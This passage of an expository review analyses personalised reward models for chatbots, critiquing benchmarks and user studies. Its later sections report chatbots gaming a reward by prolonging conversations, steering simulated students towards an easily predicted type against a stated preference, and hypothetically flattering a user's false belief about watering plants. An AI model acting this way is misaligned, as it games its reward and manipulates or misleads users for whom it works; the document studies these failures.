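More candidates increase the benefit. Suppose the candidates' true values to Greta and the model's scores both follow bell curves, with a correlation of ρ between them. Then

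pairwise accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ) / π,

and the highest-scoring of 16 candidates is on average 1.77ρ standard deviations better for her than a random one. An accuracy of 63% gives a gain of 0.70 standard deviations, and 65% gives 0.80. Two extra points of accuracy, about P-GenRM's lead over the unpersonalised baseline on PRISM, would therefore make best-of-16 sampling about a seventh more beneficial. But this assumes that the model is as accurate on the chatbot's own candidates as on the test pairs.

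Reward-guided decoding uses the reward while the chatbot is still writing. At each step, the system considers the most likely next tokens (words or parts of words) and picks the one with the highest value of

log(probability of the token) + w × (reward of the response so far, including the token).

Suppose the chatbot has written "Water the plant well" and gives a full stop a probability of 20% and the word "because" 50%. Greta's reward for the unfinished response is 1.0 with the full stop and 0.2 with "because". If w is 1, the totals are −0.61 for the full stop and −0.49 for "because", so the chatbot continues with "because". If w is 2, they are 0.39 and −0.29, so the chatbot ends the sentence. The method depends on scores for unfinished responses, although most reward models learn only from complete ones.

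The remaining option is to train the chatbot itself on the reward with reinforcement learning. In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) argue that training a separate chatbot for every user would cost too much and that best-of-N sampling is too slow, so guided decoding is the practical choice. But a developer could instead train a single chatbot that reads information about each user, as Singh and colleagues did with FSPO.

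### Do accurate reward models guide well?

Rezk and colleagues tested whether the most accurate reward models are also the best at guiding decoding. They measured what they call policy accuracy, which is how often the combined score from guided decoding, calculated for complete responses, is higher for the response that the user preferred. They then used Kendall's tau to compare the methods' rankings on policy accuracy and ordinary reward accuracy. Tau is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

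Tau was between 0.08 and 0.31 on a version of TL;DR in which users have one of two stylistic preferences, and between 0.17 and 0.29 on PRISM. With most personalised rewards, the combined score on TL;DR picked the preferred response less often than the chatbot's own probabilities did. The exception was LoRe, whose combined score was right for 81% of pairs, compared with 62% to 65% for the chatbot alone.

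These correlations are very uncertain because only eight methods have both kinds of accuracy on TL;DR. With eight methods, tau would have a standard deviation of about 0.29 even if the two accuracies were unrelated. The results are therefore consistent with both no relationship and a fairly strong one.

The PRISM test is small too. Its published accuracies are consistent with a test of 139 pairs, one for each new user, so each has a margin of error of about 8 points. VPL led in policy accuracy by at most 2 points, and with the two larger chatbots it was slightly behind. Rezk and colleagues nonetheless highlight that VPL had the highest policy accuracy despite being 9.5 points behind the unpersonalised model on reward accuracy.

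The two measures will probably still differ, because policy accuracy averages over a whole response, while generation can go wrong at a single token. If the reward model badly overrates one word, the chatbot continues from that word, and the rest of the response may change topic or length.

### Comparing responses with what people wrote

Policy accuracy is still measured on existing responses. To test generated ones, Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP from the abstracts and titles of researchers' papers. In each preference pair, the chosen response is the author's own title for an abstract, and the rejected one is the title of a similar abstract by someone else. The test measures how much the chatbot's title for the abstract overlaps with the author's. One measure of this overlap is ROUGE-1, which scores shared words on a scale from 0 to 100.

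With a 7-billion-parameter chatbot, the results for new users included:

| Method | Reward accuracy | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | – | 45.5 |
| Guided by PReF | 51.5% | 45.8 |
| Guided by LoRe | 65.6% | 46.0 |
| Guided by an unpersonalised reward model | 85.0% | 46.0 |
| Random examples in the prompt | – | 47.4 |
| Retrieved examples in the prompt | – | 48.9 |

A reward model with 85% accuracy produced titles no closer to the authors' own than one with 66% accuracy did. Across all methods and chatbot sizes, the rank correlation (tau) between reward accuracy and ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap, was slightly negative.

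This is weaker evidence against reward accuracy than it seems, because the rejected title belongs to a different paper. A model can often pick the right title by checking which one fits the abstract, without knowing anything about the author, which is probably how the unpersonalised model reached 85%. If so, its lead over LoRe mostly reflects skill at matching titles to abstracts, and a chatbot that is reading the abstract needs little help with that.

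The reward may also have had very little influence on the text. With a 1.5-billion-parameter chatbot, three reward models with accuracies between 65% and 85% all led to a ROUGE-1 score of 45.47, compared with 43.83 without guidance. The identical scores suggest that the chatbot wrote nearly the same titles whichever model guided it. If so, the improvement over no guidance came from the decoding procedure rather than from anything the reward models had learned about users.

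According to the abstract, examples in the prompt beat the best reward method by 3 to 5 points, but in the full results the lead is 2.9 points with the 7-billion-parameter chatbot and 1.7 points with the 3-billion-parameter one. With the two smaller chatbots, the best guided method beat retrieved examples by about 1.5 points. Examples may help larger chatbots partly by showing what an academic title looks like, but the experiment didn't test this by using another author's titles as a control.

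Pref-LaMP also shows why a reward model shouldn't be used to evaluate text that it guided. With the largest chatbot, GenARM, a reward model designed for scoring individual tokens, scored the titles it had guided higher than unguided ones 99.8% of the time, but the guided titles had a slightly lower ROUGE-1 score.

### Rubrics as a substitute for the user

A title is much narrower in scope than a chatbot's answer. *Personalized RewardBench* uses open-ended questions from LaMP-QA, each with a rubric listing what the person who asked it needed from an answer. Gemini-3-Flash wrote two answers to each question, one following the rubric and one deliberately avoiding it. The benchmark has 2,830 pairs of answers, each for a different user.

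Five annotators rated the answers from 1 to 5. Chosen answers averaged 4.8 to 4.9 for meeting the rubric, and rejected ones about 1.5. The chosen answers also scored higher for helpfulness and harmlessness, at 4.9 to 5.0 compared with 4.3 to 4.6, although the paper concludes that the two differ only in how well they suit the user. A reward model can therefore do better than chance by picking the answer that would be better for any user.

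Gemini-3-Flash had the highest accuracy, 75.94%, on questions about lifestyle and personal development. It wrote both answers in every pair, which may have helped it. It judged without the user's profile, so the figure mainly measures how often a general judge would choose the answer written for that user.

The paper also claims that benchmark scores predict how useful a reward model will be in practice. It tests this with six off-the-shelf reward models, using them first to pick the best of 16 responses from a small chatbot and then to train the chatbot with PPO. Another language model, Qwen2.5-32B, scored the responses against each user's rubric. The Spearman correlation (another measure of agreement between rankings) between benchmark accuracy and these scores was 0.26 for best-of-16 sampling and 0.37 for PPO.

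With six models, random rankings would give correlations with a standard deviation of 0.45, so neither result is distinguishable from zero. The corresponding figures for Ryan and colleagues' benchmark were between 0.03 and 0.14, but swapping two neighbouring models in a ranking could produce a difference of this size. The paper calls the rankings robust because each accuracy comes from about 1,000 pairs per domain. More pairs make each model's accuracy more certain, but they don't make up for having only six models.

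One of the six shows that a less accurate model can be almost as useful as a more accurate one. The smallest InternLM2 model had an average accuracy of 54%, compared with 71% for the 7-billion-parameter version. According to the bell-curve formula, best-of-16 sampling with the smaller model should have given less than a quarter of the larger model's benefit. But it raised the rubric score from 0.136 to 0.219, and the larger model raised it to 0.226.

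This is probably because the reward models judged different kinds of text in the two tests. Gemini wrote the benchmark's polished answers, while a chatbot with half a billion parameters wrote the 16 candidates. A reward model may recognise a weak chatbot's worst mistakes and still be unable to choose between two good answers. Accuracy is therefore most informative when the test pairs come from the chatbot that the reward model will be used with.

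The experiment tests whether better general-purpose reward models lead to answers that cover more of a user's rubric. None of the six models is personalised, so even a strong correlation would not be evidence for personalisation.

### Asking the people themselves

Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on 28 volunteers, although the breakdown of results covers only 25. All were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard or MIT, with a focus on science and engineering. Each volunteer compared two responses to each of 30 prompts. PReF used the first 15 comparisons to estimate the volunteer's weights, and the last 15 were the test, but the volunteers did not know this. PReF had learned its base functions entirely from simulated users who differed in seven traits, such as formality and humour.

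The test compared GPT-4o's ordinary answer, which the researchers had limited to one paragraph, with a personalised response. To produce the personalised response, GPT-4o revised the ordinary answer in many styles, and PReF selected the revision with the highest reward for the volunteer. The personalised responses had a win rate of 67%, with a 95% interval from 57.4% to 76.6%.

This interval is about twice as wide as it would be for 420 independent judgements, so it probably reflects differences between volunteers. If so, their individual win rates had a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points, whereas chance alone would produce only about 12 with 15 judgements each. The published breakdown fits this, as some volunteers almost always chose the personalised response and others were close to indifferent. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that seven traits may not cover what the indifferent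 group cares about.

Every personalised response was a revision of an earlier one, and revising might improve a response for anyone. The study didn't include revisions chosen for the average user, so it can't separate this effect from personalisation. A test on simulated users based on PRISM did include a shared reward. PReF's win rate over the original chatbot was 77% after five answers, and the shared reward's was only about 10 points lower. If the gap were also 10 points for GPT-4o and real volunteers, about 7 of the 17 points above an even split would not come from personalisation. It is also unclear how much of FSPO's 68% win rate with 50 real people came from personalisation.

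A different approach is to help people work out what they want. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) tested this with 30 participants. In the first study, 21 people judged whether a computer-controlled character behaved respectfully while picking apples on a small grid. In the second, nine decided whom a self-driving car should endanger in an unavoidable accident.

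Each participant first commented on a few varied examples. GPT-3.5 then suggested which features the person seemed to be using and which others they might consider, and the person explained why these did or didn't matter. Finally, the participant commented on the example whose label GPT-3.5 predicted with the least confidence. With the whole conversation in its prompt, GPT-3.5 then labelled new cases on the participant's behalf. The comparison version used examples and explanations but left out the discussion of features.

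| | Respectful behaviour | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Examples and explanations only | 59% | 53% |
| Small network, 30 labels from the person | 59% | 79% |
| Small network, 30 labels from everyone | 48% | 77% |

The first column shows balanced accuracy, which weights both labels equally. The dialogue improved accuracy by 9 points in the first study (95% interval 5 to 13) and by 12 points in the second (interval 4 to 27).

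Whether the dialogue is worth the effort depends on the task. In the second study, the dialogue took participants 18 minutes on average, and they could label about 30 scenarios in 7 minutes. A small network trained on 30 labels was 14 points more accurate than the dialogue, so labelling would have been faster and better. In the first study, where people disagreed more about what counts as respectful, the dialogue was 9 points better than a network trained on the person's labels, and the shared network did no better than guessing.

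Some of the improvement may have come from the dialogue bringing participants' labels closer to the model's predictions. Participants labelled the test cases after the dialogue, and five people in the first study reconsidered their idea of respect in response to GPT-3.5's suggestions. If GPT-3.5 persuades someone that collecting rubbish is respectful and then predicts that label, its accuracy rises even though it has learned nothing about their original view. A group that labelled the cases before the dialogue would have helped to separate learning from persuasion.

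Blair and colleagues also didn't use the resulting rewards to control the character or the car. Their study therefore supports using dialogue to predict people's judgements, but it doesn't show whether the participants would have liked the resulting behaviour.

### A win rate without the users

Nam and colleagues did generate responses for new PRISM users, to test the summaries that PLUS writes. They took two prompts for each of 308 unseen participants and had GPT-4o answer with and without the participant's summary. The version with the summary won 72% of the comparisons with GPT-4o and 69% with GPT-4.1.

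The study used the reward model that receives each person's self-stated preferences, rather than the participants, to judge these responses. That model predicts only about 62% of real choices correctly.

Suppose a share p of users truly prefer the personalised response, and the judge is right with probability a, whichever response the user prefers. The expected win rate is then

p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − a).

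With a = 62%, the expected win rate can't exceed 62%, even if every user prefers the personalised response. Mistakes in the recorded choices make the judge seem less accurate than it is. If people choose against their stable preferences 20% of the time, the judge would agree with those preferences 70% of the time, so the highest expected win rate would be 70%. A result of 72% would then mean that practically everyone preferred the personalised response.

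More likely, one of the assumptions is wrong. The judge might be more accurate on these pairs than on PRISM's, or it might score the detailed, balanced answers that the summaries encourage higher, whoever the user is. Giving GPT-4o a single instruction to write such answers for everyone would test the second possibility. For now, the 72% shows that the summaries change GPT-4o's answers in ways that this reward model scores highly.

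### Learning about the user during the conversation

PReF and PLUS need information about Greta before they can help her, but a chatbot could instead ask her for it during the conversation. In *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot to do this while teaching students. The students were all simulated, and some preferred stories while others preferred hands-on activities.

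After each turn, a language model reads the conversation and estimates the probability of each type of student. The chatbot earns an extra reward equal to the increase in the probability of the true type. For example, if this probability rises from 50% to 90% after the chatbot asks how the student likes to learn, the chatbot earns 0.4. If later answers leave the estimate at 90%, it earns nothing more. Over the whole conversation, these rewards add up to the final probability minus the initial one.

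A simpler design rewards the chatbot for a high probability at every turn. In the example, the chatbot would earn 0.4 per turn, or 4 after ten turns, so it would gain by keeping the conversation going. Wan and colleagues found that chatbots trained this way learned to prolong their conversations.

They compared three versions of the reward with ordinary training, which used a reward model that ignored the type of student. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged which of two conversations was better personalised and which was better overall:

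| Extra reward | Win rate for personalisation | Win rate for overall quality |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in probability | 75% | 40% |
| Increase in log probability | 74% | 58% |
| Probability at every turn | 63% | 41% |

Two of the three versions made the conversations more personal but worse overall. In theory, an extra reward for increases should not change which behaviour is best in the long run, because the chatbot can't earn more by repeating itself. But training stops before it finds the best behaviour, so the extra reward can still affect the result. The log version did well on both measures, but it is one of several designs the researchers tried.

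This test is about as easy as personalisation can be, because there were only two types of student and one direct question was usually enough to tell them apart. The researchers also built a harder task, in which a chatbot recommends exercise plans to simulated users with 20 attributes, but they used it only to show that a scripted questioner could succeed, which it did 88% of the time. Training also requires the user's true type, which is known for simulated students but not for Greta.

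### Costs to the user

A chatbot rewarded for understanding users might learn to steer them towards a type that is easy to predict. Wan and colleagues saw this when they rewarded the chatbot for making its estimate of a student's type more certain, whether or not the estimate was correct. The chatbot learned to steer every conversation towards hands-on activities, which made the estimate certain. It did very well with the half of students who liked such activities and worst of all with the half who liked stories. In one conversation, a student said that they preferred stories and the chatbot still insisted on a hands-on activity.

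The proposed remedy is to reward correct estimates rather than confident ones. The win rates for personalisation support this, at least with simulated students. With real users, a chatbot would need another way to check its estimate, such as the user's later choices. But the chatbot may have influenced those choices, as happened with some participants' ideas of respect in the study by Blair and colleagues.

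Training a chatbot too hard on an imperfect reward can also make its answers worse by the user's own criteria. In the PPO experiment in *Personalized RewardBench*, two of the six trained chatbots scored 0.09 and 0.08 on the users' rubrics, below the original chatbot's 0.136. Developers usually limit this problem with a penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot, but the experiment set the penalty to zero, so it doesn't show how often the problem would occur with the usual penalty. Picking the best of 16 responses improved the score with all six reward models, probably because every candidate was still something the original chatbot would write.

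Personalisation could also reinforce a user's mistakes. Suppose Omar believes that houseplants need water every day, and he picks whichever answer agrees with him. A reward model that learns this preference will predict his choices more accurately, but best-of-16 sampling will then give him the most agreeable of 16 answers, which will kill his plants if he follows it. This would look like a success in an accuracy test on his recorded choices, and possibly also in a study that asked him which answer he preferred.

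There is little direct evidence on how often this happens or whether personalised answers are less safe. In *Personalized RewardBench*, answers that follow the user's rubric were rated more helpful and more harmless than answers written to avoid it, but they were not compared with ordinary answers. The rubrics also describe what people needed to know, so following them is unlikely to involve flattery. A better test would ask personalised and ordinary versions of each chatbot questions about which the user holds a false belief, then compare how often each version corrects it.

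Nam and colleagues suggest showing users their summaries and letting them edit or remove parts, though they haven't tested this. Greta could then correct her summary if it wrongly described her as wanting long answers. This would help Omar less, because he might read that he likes to be told he is right about watering and see nothing to correct. For him, the system could first check every candidate answer for accuracy and safety with a non-personalised reward model, then apply his personal reward only to the answers that pass.
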